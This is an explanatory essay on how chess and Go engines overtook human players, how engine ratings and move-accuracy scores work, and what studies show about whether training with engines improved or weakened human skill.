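# What professional chess shows about human skill and oversight once machines surpass people

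## How engines overtook people and how a chess move is measured

Chess is a board game for two players, with fixed rules, no dice and no hidden information. A chess engine is a computer program that evaluates chess positions and chooses moves. The best-known engine, Stockfish, is free and runs on a phone. Engines passed the best human players sometime between 1997 and about 2006, but professionals still train, travel to tournaments and earn a living from the game. Chess is therefore a rare case where one can study what happened to human skill after a machine became better at the same task, and whether the people it overtook can still check its work.

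### From Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon split the problem of choosing a chess move into two parts: search, which runs through possible moves and replies, and evaluation, which puts a number on the positions at the end of each line. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) treats this division as the foundation of computer chess. IBM's Deep Blue worked this way, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) attributes the victory largely to hardware that could calculate 200 million moves a second.

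One short match against one man is weak evidence that machines had passed people, and IBM did not sell Deep Blue. For players, the change that mattered came when programs on ordinary PCs overtook them. According to Bilalić and colleagues, these programs rivalled the world's best players by the end of the 1990s, and in the early 2000s top players reported that they could no longer outplay them. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests programs against one another, had calibrated its ratings in 2000 with games against humans. In June 2006 Rybka became the first program to pass 2900 on its list, a rating no human has reached. Machines therefore overtook people between about 2002 and 2006, though the exact year depends on the hardware and on what counts as proof.

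A second jump came in December 2017, when the AI laboratory DeepMind released the first games of AlphaZero. The program had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and it beat Stockfish in a match. AlphaZero still searched, but its judgement came from a neural network instead of rules programmers had written by hand. Players had little to study at first because DeepMind published only ten games, followed by another 200 a year later. In 2018 an open-source project, Leela Chess Zero, made the same method available to everyone.

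Stockfish's developers then borrowed the idea, adding a small neural network to the code on 6 August 2020 and releasing the result as Stockfish 12 on 2 September. The Stockfish team reported that the new version typically won at least ten times as many game pairs against Stockfish 11 as it lost. The current version, Stockfish 19, dates from September 2026 and is up to 44 rating points stronger than Stockfish 18, according to its release notes.

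Humans were far behind engines even before Stockfish added a neural network. The Stockfish developers estimated that Stockfish 11, on a four-core PC, could play the human champion on equal terms with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds against two hours. Nobody tested this in a match, and the developers have a stake in the program, but their estimate gives an idea of the gap.

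### What a rating measures

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players. A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With no difference the formula gives 0.5. With a gap of 700 points, 10^(−1.75) is about 0.018, and the expected score is 1/1.018, or about 0.98. Over a hundred games the weaker side would collect a little under two points, which could be three or four draws and not a single win. (Bilalić and colleagues equate a 700-point gap with a 99.9% chance of winning. That's too high, since an expected score of 0.999 needs a gap of about 1,200 points.)

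The formula can also be used to estimate a rating gap from results. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that when the developers tested the neural network in 60,000 fast games against the old Stockfish, it won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 63%, which corresponds to a gap of 93 points.

Magnus Carlsen currently has the top human rating, 2804, which ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) notes is his lowest since November 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind. (FIDE is the International Chess Federation, which sets the rules, ratings and sanctions for over-the-board chess.) The volunteer testing group CCRL rated the top engine, Stockfish, at about 3650 in November 2026, in games at 15 minutes per 40 moves. The gap of roughly 850 points gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.99.

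There is some reason to doubt that subtraction, because engines earn their ratings against other engines, and a rating only means something within the pool of opponents that produced it. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on a list for shuffled starting positions and 3829 on a list for another variant. The program is the same, so the 264-point difference comes from the conditions and the pool. Draws also compress the ratings. Two top engines starting from a balanced position draw nearly every game, so testers often start from openings that favor one side, and the choice of openings changes the ratings.

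To place Stockfish accurately on the human scale, a person would have to play it until they had at least a handful of wins and draws, which the Stockfish FAQ calls "an almost impossible task". Pohl (2026), who keeps another engine list, now labels his figures "Celo", for computer Elo, instead of Elo. Engines are certainly much stronger than any human, but the 850-point figure is only approximate.

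### How an engine picks a move

To choose a move for White, an engine looks at Black's possible replies to each option, then at White's answers to those, and so on. It gives the position at the end of each line a number, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. It then works backward from these numbers, assuming that each side chooses its best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed result. Programmers call this minimax. They count its depth in half-moves, so finding a checkmate in five moves takes a depth of nine.

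Chess has too many possible continuations for an engine to search them all deeply. White has 20 possible first moves, and a typical middlegame position offers more. The Stockfish developers estimate that even at millions of positions a second, a complete search would stall at a depth of eight or perhaps ten. The engine therefore drops branches that look poor, searches doubtful ones only shallowly, and follows forcing moves such as checks further than the rest. It repeats the whole process one half-move deeper each time, so it can return to branches it dropped earlier. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 examined on average only about 1.5 moves at each step, or some 640 million positions in total. A full search with 30 moves at each step would cover a number of positions 74 digits long.

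Because of this pruning, Stockfish sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that a plain, exhaustive search would have found at a lower depth. An engine's evaluation is a very good estimate, not a proof, and it usually improves with more time.

Experts used to write an engine's evaluation by hand, as a formula over familiar chess concepts. The neural network replaced that formula with numbers learned from examples. Developers trained the first version on millions of positions that an engine had already searched to a moderate depth, so the network learned to estimate roughly what a search would return without running one. The handcrafted formula, the part of the evaluation that a chess player could have read, stayed in the program as an alternative until the developers deleted it in 2024. The engine gives the user a number and a line of moves. It may correctly favour exchanging a knight for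 a bishop, but Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWN* that extracting the reason from its evaluation is itself a hard problem.

### Centipawn loss and accuracy

Engines express their evaluation of a position in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An evaluation of +200 centipawns traditionally meant an advantage worth about two extra pawns. Stockfish still uses the term, but since version 15.1, released in December 2022, +100 has meant that Stockfish has a 50% chance of winning from that position against an equally strong opponent.

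Centipawn loss is how much worse a move is than the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. If the best move keeps the position at +30 and the player's move leaves it at −20, the loss is 50. A player's average loss over a game is a simple measure of how well they played, where lower is better.

It misleads badly once a game is decided. A player who is eight pawns ahead and carelessly gives one back will still win. A player who drops a pawn from a level position may well lose the game because of it. Centipawn loss treats the two mistakes as equal. Lichess, a free chess website, deals with this by first converting each evaluation into a winning chance:

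Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

The curve is steep around zero and flattens towards both ends. A second formula then turns the drop in winning chance into a score for the move:

Accuracy% = 103.1668 × exp(−0.04354 × (Win% before − Win% after)) − 3.1669

Here are the two careless players, each giving away exactly one pawn's worth:

| | From a level position | From eight pawns ahead |
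|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before and after | 0 → −100 | +800 → +700 |
| Centipawn loss | 100 | 100 |
| Winning chance before and after | 50.0% → 40.9% | 95.0% → 92.9% |
| Winning chance lost | 9.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Accuracy of the move | 66 | 91 |

Accuracy measures how well a player's moves preserved their chances of winning, as judged by an engine, with a maximum score of 100. Even the best move cannot raise those chances, because the engine's evaluation of the position already takes that move into account. Weaker moves lower them.

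To score a whole game, Lichess divides it into overlapping stretches, measures how much the winning chance swings within each, and gives more weight to moves from stretches with larger swings. It then averages the result with a harmonic mean, a type of average that a single terrible move pulls down sharply. Lichess says it tuned this formula to match the scores players expect. Other sites use different formulas, so accuracy scores from two sites aren't comparable.

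The winning chances come from games between players rated around 2300, which is well above club level but well below the elite. A beginner who is a pawn down has probably lost less than 9 points of winning chance, while a grandmaster, who holds the highest title in chess, has probably lost more.

A bigger limitation is that no engine score measures how hard a move was to find. A player whose opponent blundered early may spend the rest of the game making obvious captures and finish with 96% accuracy, and Lichess warns users against reading such a figure as a sign of cheating. Strong players, on the other hand, steer into complicated positions where both sides make more mistakes. A change in average accuracy may therefore reflect a change in the kind of positions people play rather than in how well they play them.

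### What engines do for people, and why the record is useful

Chess engines have five main uses, and often the same free program serves for all of them. Players train with engines by playing practice games against them and using them to find errors after a game. Engines are also the source of most opening preparation, meaning moves worked out before a game and then played from memory. A few forms of chess allow engine help during play. A human and one or more engines playing together as one side are called a centaur, and in correspondence chess, where players take days or weeks over a move, the main international federation allows engine use. Commentators, websites and researchers use engines to evaluate moves. Some players also use them to cheat in ordinary tournament games, where engine help during play is forbidden, and investigators try to detect this partly through statistics.

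Chess is such good evidence because engines can judge human moves. Tournament players write down every move, and collectors have gathered these records for decades; one commercial database holds almost ten million games. Anyone can run a game from 1985 through a 2026 engine and grade each move by the same standard as a game from last week. Bilalić and colleagues used this method to grade over 11.6 million moves, made by leading players and their opponents between 1985 and 2021, to find out whether elite play had improved. They skipped the first ten moves of each game because players at that level mostly know them by heart, so scoring them would measure memory.

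Professional chess has a full record of decisions and a judge, the engine, that everybody accepts as better than the players. Most other professions leave no such record, and those that do usually have no such judge. But the engine grades moves, not thinking. A player who finds the best move gets the same score whether they calculated it, played it by habit or remembered it from engine analysis that morning. For that reason Ciancarini and Pareschi, in sorting 84 lines of recent chess research, refused to count high move quality by itself as evidence of planning.

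The difference matters for two terms from outside chess. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with machine help. A player whose strength never changed between 1995 and 2015 fell far behind the machines but was not deskilled. Oversight is a person's ability to notice, judge and correct what an AI system does. Grandmasters do something close to this during preparation, when an engine recommends a strange move and they have to decide whether to trust it in a game that counts. They can't use an engine during the game, so they are regularly tested on what they can still do without one, which is seldom true of pilots and doctors who work with automation.

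## Whether the best players' moves have improved

Today's best chess players choose better moves than the best players of 1985, as judged by a chess engine. The improvement is small and gradual, and it is hard to show that engines caused it. The evidence is clearer in Go, a board game in which machines overtook people very quickly.

### The top 20 from 1985 to 2021

For each year, Bilalić and colleagues selected the world's 20 highest-rated players, 20 highest-rated juniors (under 20) and 20 highest-rated seniors (over 65). They collected the games these players played that year at normal tournament speed and used Stockfish 16, at a search depth of 15, to grade the moves. The 11.6 million moves are split evenly between the selected players and their opponents. The researchers excluded the first ten moves of each game. They also excluded everything after move 60, because positions with very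 few pieces left are unusually hard for people.

The top group's accuracy stayed about level until the mid-1990s, rose until the early 2010s, flattened out, and fell in 2020 and 2021. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of moves on which the top 20 matched Stockfish's first choice rose by only about 2%. Juniors improved slowly at first, sharply in the late 1990s, and then slowly again until the early 2010s. The seniors' scores fluctuated for decades, partly because many of them didn't play every year, and then rose from the mid-2010s.

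The researchers compared players with engines using the rating of the strongest program on the Swedish list each year. They left out Deep Blue and AlphaZero because nobody could train with them. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that two series rise together in a perfect linear relation, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation. For errors, a negative correlation means improvement.

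| Correlation with engine strength | Top 20 | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Share of moves matching the engine's choice | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.18* |
| Average centipawn loss | −0.71 | −0.49 | −0.62 |
| Inaccuracies (50 to 100 centipawns) | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| Blunders (200 centipawns or more) | −0.29* | −0.14* | −0.45 |

*Not statistically significant.

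The top 20 players made small inaccuracies less often as engines got stronger, but their blunders showed no clear link to engine strength. Most of the differences between age groups are too uncertain to interpret. The only one that passed a formal test was that the top 20's share of moves that matched the engine's tracked engine strength more closely than the seniors' share did.

Bilalić and colleagues also wanted to know whether the improvement came in sudden jumps, so they used change-point analysis. This method fits a line that may break at some unknown year T, and it estimates T from the data along with a range of plausible years. In the version that fitted best, the score is flat before the break and follows a new line after it:

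score = a, before year T

score = b + c × (year − T), from year T onward

Each age group has its own T and slope c. The researchers compared eleven models, including a straight line, by hiding one data point at a time and checking how well each model predicted it. The best model beat the second-best by 4.3 standard errors, where about 2 is the usual threshold. It also did best when they fitted the models to games with white and predicted the same players' games with black.

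For juniors the break came around 1999, with nearly all the estimates between 1998 and 2000. For seniors it came in the mid-2010s. The top 20 had no clear break in accuracy, and the break in their share of matching moves came around 1986, the second year of the series. A break that early means the share rose gently over the whole period, with no later jump. It also doesn't fit well with the researchers' own smoothed curves, which show no improvement in the top group until the mid-1990s. The date matters because the engines of the 1980s were of little use to a world-class player.

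Neural engines brought no visible gain in the quality of the best players' moves. Bilalić and colleagues write in their introduction that the best players improved markedly in both the late 1990s and the late 2010s, but their results don't support the second improvement. Only the seniors were getting better by then, and they had begun improving before the new engines were available. Even that improvement may not be real, because the early figures for seniors are based on only a few hundred moves.

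Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" and changed his style, giving up material more readily for long-term activity. From July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 games unbeaten, with 42 wins and 83 draws. His moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his most accurate, but he had scored higher for accuracy in 2012 and 2013, before neural chess engines existed.

### Champions and child grandmasters

Players were improving long before they had engines. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) studies world champions and their opponents. According to a press summary, Scimex's *Chess players ‘peak’ in their mid-thirties*, the researchers compared more than 1.6 million moves from 1890 to 2014 with an engine's choices and found that play had generally improved over the whole period. Individual players improved quickly until their early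 twenties and peaked at about 35. So at least part of the rise since 1985 may continue an older trend.

That trend did speed up in the mid to late 1990s. By Bilalić and colleagues' reading, the share of best moves rose by more than 8% between 1995 and 2010, about four times the rise they found for the top 20. They suspect the choice of players explains the difference. World champions and their opponents are a small group, so one unusually precise champion can shift the average a good deal.

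Strittmatter and colleagues also found that players were reaching a high level at younger ages. They tied this shift to cohort effects, which depend on when someone was born, rather than period effects, which reach everybody in the same year. A new tool that helped all players equally as soon as it appeared should produce a period effect. A cohort effect suggests that growing up with better training matters more, and the researchers name digital technology as one possible cause. The juniors' jump around 1999 fits this explanation well.

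The youngest grandmasters have also been getting younger. To earn the title, a player needs a rating of 2500 and three norms, which are tournament results at grandmaster level. Bobby Fischer earned it in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and his record lasted until Judit Polgár broke it by about two months in 1991. In 2002 Sergey Karjakin became a grandmaster at 12 years and 7 months. His record stood until 30 June 2021, when Abhimanyu Mishra earned his last norm at 12 years, 4 months and 25 days, according to FIDE's *Abhimanyu Mishra is the youngest Grandmaster in history*.

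Mishra still held the record in late October 2026. Faustino Oro of Argentina had come close that May, at 12 years, 6 months and 26 days, as Crowther (2026) reported in *Sardinia World Chess Festival 2026 (9)*. The next challenger is Roman Shogdzhiev, an 11-year-old from Russia. He has eight months to earn one more norm, according to ChessBase's *Second GM norm puts 11-year-old Shogdzhiev on course for historic achievement* (2026).

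The record therefore fell by two years and nine months between 1991 and 2002, and by only 66 days in the 24 years since. Most of the drop came as powerful PCs and the internet reached children's homes, and very little came after neural engines appeared. But a record reflects only one child's achievement, and it also depends on which families can afford coaches and many tournaments. It must also get harder to lower, since a twelve-year-old has had only a few years to learn the game.

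### Engines, the internet or a larger pool of players

Almost anything that rose steadily between 1985 and 2021 could show a correlation of 0.75 with engine strength. If two series rise over time and are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the year. For example, if engine ratings correlated at 0.95 with the year and players' accuracy at 0.79, the two would correlate at 0.75 even if no player had ever used an engine.

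A tougher test would be whether players improved most just after engines did. The correlations in the table can't show this because they compare yearly levels, but the general pattern doesn't suggest that they did. Engines got stronger throughout the 1980s while the top players' accuracy stayed flat, and kept getting stronger in the 2010s after players' accuracy had levelled off.

To explain both flat stretches, Bilalić and colleagues argue that an engine is little help to a player who is much better than it is, and that once the engine is far ahead, extra strength adds little to its value as a trainer. This is plausible, and research on the home chess computers sold from 1977 onward supports the first half, but the explanation could also fit a wide range of other results. The researchers had predicted in advance that top players and juniors would benefit more than seniors, and the data only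 partly supported this.

The timing also makes it harder to credit engines with the improvement. On the Swedish list, the best program didn't reach Kasparov's 1985 rating until around 2002. By then, the top players' accuracy had been rising since the mid-1990s, and the juniors had already improved sharply. Engines could still have helped, because a program can catch a grandmaster's tactical oversights without being the better player overall, but databases and the internet fit the timing at least as well.

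Before the 1990s an ambitious player depended on books, coaches and whatever opponents lived nearby. Within a few years a teenager with a PC had a strong engine, a huge collection of games and opponents from all over the world. Carlsen grew up in Norway, a country with little chess tradition, and still became the best player in the world, but it is unclear whether he owed more to the engine, the database or the online opponents. All three reached players at about the same time, so the yearly averages cannot separate their effects. Bilalić and colleagues call their evidence on the 1990s "largely circumstantial".

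The top 20 could also improve without any training tool, because they are different people in different years. If more children around the world take up serious chess, the best 20 of them will be stronger, even if nobody learns any better than before.

### What happened in Go

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. From October 2017, anyone with suitable hardware could study with Leela Zero, an open-source superhuman Go engine.

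In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues graded more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used the superhuman engine KataGo to measure how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17. Their method compares players with themselves over time, so stronger newcomers replacing weaker veterans cannot explain the rise, though they could explain a rise in the chess averages.

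Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. For each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. Before superhuman engines, such a novel move scored 0.61 points lower on their quality index than a familiar one, other things equal. Afterwards, familiar moves had improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which left novel moves 0.09 points behind. But since each game has just one such move, these moves can't directly account for much of the overall improvement.

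Memorizing the engine's moves probably contributed to the professionals' improvement, but they had also become better at judging positions they hadn't prepared. About 40% of their moves matched KataGo's choice. Shin and colleagues set these aside and found that the other 60% had improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though 99% of games have reached a position sequence new to the records by move 21. Players also replied better just after an opponent departed from the engine's line.

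The timing suggests that access to an engine mattered more than seeing one win. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals between 2014 and 2020. The players' moves barely improved in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, then improved markedly after the open-source program Leela Zero was released. The researchers attribute this to players being able to see the reasons for a program's moves. AlphaGo's games showed only the moves, while the open-source programs also showed their evaluations of the alternatives and the moves they predicted would follow. But players could also practise against these programs and use them to analyse any position, so it isn't clear that seeing the engine's analysis made the difference.

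Some Korean Go professionals were in the army when the programs came out and could not study with them. Shin and colleagues used these players as a comparison group and found that they did not improve. This is better evidence that engines improve play than anything in the chess data, because the soldiers were also exposed to AlphaGo's victory and any general change in fashion. But soldiers presumably also miss ordinary training and practice with strong opponents, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with engines.

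Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured the improvement in 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. Before a superhuman engine was publicly available, the average professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. That loss then fell by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players made fewer serious errors, and their worst mistake in a game became smaller. Players at every skill level improved, but weaker professionals improved more than stronger ones, and younger players more than older ones.

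Choi and colleagues found that the improvement in move quality eventually helped players win games. This answers the objection that players who study with an engine will naturally score better when an engine rates their moves. Neither side may consult a program in matches between people, so imitating an engine should not help players win unless it makes them stronger.

The history of playing style is less straightforward. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) treats a position as a network of stone groups and disputed areas. Two of these are strongly linked if the same moves tend to change the Go program KataGo's forecast of who will control each. The researchers define strategic tension as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which is high when many parts of the board depend on one another at once.

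In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began rising around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues note that the start of the rise coincides with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were far weaker than professionals, so something else probably started it. Tension also measures style rather than quality, since among amateurs it falls as players get better.

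### Why Go jumped and chess did not

Part of the contrast comes from which moves the researchers studied. Shin and colleagues graded only the first 60 moves of each Go game, counting both players' moves, while a professional game lasts more than 200. Choi and colleagues' 749,190 moves come to exactly 30 per game. In the Korean data, play improved in moves 1 to 50, but no improvement was visible in moves 51 to 140. In chess, Bilalić and colleagues instead excluded each side's first ten moves. They might have found a larger effect of engines if they had included the openings, but much of it would have been memory. Chess preparation often runs well past move ten, so their scores probably still include some memorized engine analysis.

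The size of the leap in machine strength surely mattered too. Bilalić and colleagues cite ratings of about 2000 for the best Go program before the neural-network era, almost 4000 for the best human and more than 5000 for the programs that followed. Go professionals went from having no machine worth consulting to having a superhuman one in under two years. Chess players had already been training with engines stronger than themselves for a decade when AlphaZero appeared. Bilalić and colleagues put the gain from neural engines at less than 30 rating points. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of 93 in fast games, but even that is small compared with the lead engines already had over humans. If engines did help chess players, they did so gradually from the 1990s onward, and we would expect the players' moves to have improved gradually too.

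The choice of players matters less. The Go studies include hundreds of professionals, while the chess study includes only the elite, who have less left to learn. But strong Go professionals improved too, so studying only the elite would have shrunk the measured gain but not removed it. Top chess players may also be closer to perfect play. Some have averaged 97% accuracy over a whole year, which leaves little room for improvement on that scale.

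I think yearly averages alone are a poor way to test whether the gradual arrival of chess engines or the omission of the openings is the explanation. Studying chess professionals who lost access to engines for a year or two, as the Korean soldiers did, would be far more informative.

### The dip in 2020 and 2021

The accuracy of both the top 20 and the juniors fell in the last two years of the series. The change-point analysis did not detect a significant break there, but Bilalić and colleagues considered the drop large enough to need explaining. They suggest the unusual playing conditions during the pandemic as a cause, though earlier research had found that such conditions had an effect smaller than this drop. They also mention shorter thinking times, but they had excluded rapid and blitz games, so this could only matter if normal tournament games had become faster too.

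Players may also have been taking more risks, avoiding well-analyzed lines in favor of complicated fights, which lower both sides' accuracy. Cerioli and colleagues describe something similar in Go, where professionals now keep more of the board unsettled but make more errors as the fights accumulate, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. In chess, rising draw rates could raise accuracy, since a quiet draw is easy to play accurately.

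The seniors' results are a good reason not to read the dip as simply a loss of skill. By the end of the period, players over 65 were making significantly better moves than the best players under 20, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the world's top 20. These scores would not make the seniors favorites in a match, because they may have been playing simpler positions, or weaker opponents who set them fewer problems. Carlsen's unbeaten run also shows that a player can get excellent results without setting a personal record for accuracy.

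The grading may have contributed slightly. Elite players prepare with much deeper searches than the study's depth of 15, so they will occasionally play a strong move that the shallower search underrates.

Ratings can't show whether the decline was real, since they would hardly change if everyone got slightly worse together. Grading the seasons after 2021 in the same way would help, because a pandemic effect should have faded by now, while a real decline or a riskier style would still be visible. Telling those last two apart would also require measuring how hard each position was for a human to play.

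## How training with engines builds or weakens skill

Yearly averages can't show how individual players use their engines. One player studies a position and chooses a move before checking it with the engine, while another asks for the best move straight away. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) explains the terms education researchers use for these habits. Instrumental help-seekers ask for just enough help to carry on by themselves, while executive help-seekers want somebody to complete the next step for them. In earlier research, asking for completed steps made the task easier but was associated with poorer learning afterwards. Engines allow both habits because they can supply a move as easily as they can grade one.

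### Home chess computers, 1977 to 2000

The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) reports that worldwide sales reached 1.4 million in 1981. Soviet players had to wait until 1989, because no Soviet manufacturer made a competitive model and a Western embargo on electronics, in force from 1979, made imports almost impossible. An owner could play a full game at any hour, lose it and find out which ideas had failed. Playing this way is mostly try-first training, though nobody recorded how owners used their machines.

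The twelve-year delay allowed Gaessler and Piezunka to estimate the effect with a difference-in-differences design. The basic idea is to take the change in Western players' ratings after 1977 and subtract the change in Soviet players' ratings over the same years. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Western players gained 30 points and Soviet players 19. The 19 points stand for whatever was improving players everywhere, and the remaining 11 are the estimated effect of the machines. The full model does the same for thousands of players at once:

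rating = player's own level + β × access + effect of age + effect of year

The player's own level accounts for lasting differences between individuals. The age term removes the usual rise and decline over a career, and the year term removes anything that affected both regions at the same time. Access is 0 for everyone through 1976, 1 for Western players from 1977, and 1 for Soviet players from 1989. The quantity of interest is β, the gain from access.

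The method only works if Western and Soviet players would have developed in parallel without the machines. To check this, the researchers estimated the difference between the two groups year by year. They found no systematic difference before 1977, a Western advantage while only Western players had machines, and a return to the common trend after 1989.

The data cover 19,285 players and more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000. The weakest players had ratings of about 1800, so these were serious competitors. Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points on average. The estimate is 14 points using only the years up to 1988 and 9 using only the years from 1977 onward.

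A gain of 11 rating points raises a player's expected score against a former equal only from 50% to 51.6%. But the figure is an average over everyone in the region, including people who never used a chess computer. If half of the Western players trained with one, the gain per user would be about 22 points. Ratings may also understate the improvement, because many of a Western player's opponents were improving too. In games between Western and Soviet players, access to chess computers raised the probability of winning by 6 percentage points, which implies a rating gap of roughly 20 points or more.

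Around 1989, Soviet players gained access to more than chess computers. They could also travel more freely, buy Western books and enter Western tournaments, and any of these changes might explain their improvement. Gaessler and Piezunka therefore looked for an effect that only the computers would have had. Early chess computers did not vary their play, so they always opened with the same move when they had White. This made them better opponents when the human took White, and people who trained with them typically did so. If the computers caused the improvement, players should have improved more in their tournament games with White than with Black.

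The researchers graded more than 21 million moves with Stockfish to find out. Access to chess computers reduced average centipawn loss by 0.71 with White, which was statistically significant, and by 0.38 with Black, which was not. This is the expected pattern, but the difference between the two figures is not significant (p between 0.1 and 0.2), so the check supports the explanation only weakly. The improvement for both colors combined was not significant either. The evidence that chess computers helped players therefore comes mainly from ratings and results.

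Comparing players within the same region provides better support. Only those weaker than the best chess computer on sale that year gained clearly from having access. The researchers then repeated the analysis as if the machines were 250 or 500 points stronger than they were. This moved many players who were stronger than the machines into the group that should have benefited, and the estimated effect shrank considerably. Freer travel would not produce this pattern, because its effect would not depend on how a player compared with the latest chess computer. The result also fits the accuracy of the top 20 players, which stayed flat in the 1980s.

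Players with few human opponents benefited more from training with engines. In countries where the number of chess events per player was one standard deviation higher, the gain was about a quarter smaller. Western players with access to engines also entered fewer tournaments, apparently because they no longer needed them for practice. Vladimir Kramnik, who grew up in Russia, later recalled having no engine to train with, though he still became world champion.

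### Mistakes that machines don't make

Strong club players win many of their games because their opponent gets tired or careless. Gaessler and Piezunka suspected that people who trained with machines would see fewer such lapses and so get less practice at punishing them. They looked at games between Western and Soviet players and defined a blunder as a move in the worst tenth by centipawn loss. An opponent's blunder raised the probability of winning by 32 percentage points for players without access to chess computers and by just under 30 for players with access.

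Access to chess computers raised the probability of winning by 7.7 percentage points in games where the opponent didn't blunder and by 4.9 points in games where the opponent did. The researchers conclude that players who trained with machines did not learn to exploit human mistakes. I think the numbers support a milder conclusion, that the machines helped in both kinds of game but helped less when the opponent blundered. Very bad moves also aren't always lapses of concentration, since difficult positions cause them too, and the early machines made many errors themselves.

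Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a chess computer might train people better if it occasionally blundered as a human does, so that the player has to stay alert. Their INSEAD Knowledge article, *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, recommends mixing machine training with practice against people.

### A button that reveals the best move

The best evidence on how asking for the answer affects learning comes from *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025). The study recruited 216 chess club members who had been training for at least a year, about half of them aged 18 or younger. For 12 weeks they practised at home on a custom platform, alongside their normal lessons with a coach. Participants were paid $10 and could earn bonuses of up to $150, according to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026).

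Every student played against an engine set to their own level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the platform alerted the student that an optimal move existed without revealing it. If the student found the move, the platform confirmed it. If not, the platform revealed the move and explained why it mattered. The researchers randomly assigned students to this version or to one with an additional button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. The button was the only difference between the versions, according to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' page about the platform.

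| | Automatic tips only | Automatic tips and button |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that a good move exists | Yes | Yes |
| Correction after the student's move | Yes | Yes |
| Best move on request, before moving | No | Yes |
| Improvement after 12 weeks, tested without help | 64% | 30% |

The students with the button learned less than half as much as the others, despite having more help. They looked like better players during training because they were playing some of the engine's moves. According to Poulidis's INSEAD Knowledge article *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, the others gradually caught up with them even in these assisted games. When the researchers tested everyone without assistance, the students who had trained with the button did substantially worse.

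The difference remained when the researchers retested the students some weeks after the training ended, Knowledge at Wharton reports. This matters because losing a familiar aid can also make people perform worse for a short while. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had used AI for about ten minutes did worse and gave up more often once it was gone. People don't forget how to do a task in ten minutes, so those participants were probably less willing to try. A gap that lasts for weeks more likely comes from a difference in what the students learned.

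The percentages measure performance on the researchers' own tests, not rating gains, so they don't mean that a club player becomes 64% stronger in three months. The useful result is the comparison between the two groups.

### Less practice, and worse practice

Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games. Many said in surveys that using it took away their sense of accomplishment and made training less rewarding. One student told the researchers, "I want to think for myself, not use the button."

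Playing fewer games can explain only part of the gap, so the students must also have learned less from each game. If learning were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have cut the improvement from 64% to about 49%, but the actual improvement was 30%. By this rough estimate, the missing games account for a bit less than half of the difference. Their real share is probably smaller, since the last games in a long course of training usually teach less than the first.

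In the study, asking for help harmed learning when positions were difficult but within the student's reach. It had little effect when they were easy or far beyond the student's ability. A student who works at a difficult but manageable position for a few minutes may find the move, and if not, has at least thought about the position before seeing the correction. A student who presses the help button sees the same move and explanation without doing that thinking first.

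This contrast doesn't seem to be peculiar to chess. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI that gave students the answers harmed their learning, while a version of the same model that gave teacher-designed hints instead avoided nearly all of that harm.

Feedback after play does not always improve skill either. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 people on an online chess platform who could choose when to ask for AI feedback. They were far more likely to ask after succeeding than after failing. Feedback on failures improved their later performance, while feedback on successes reduced it. Reviewing a win with an engine is pleasant, but there is less to correct. The Poulidis platform also took away the choice of when to get feedback, by correcting students whenever they missed an important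 move.

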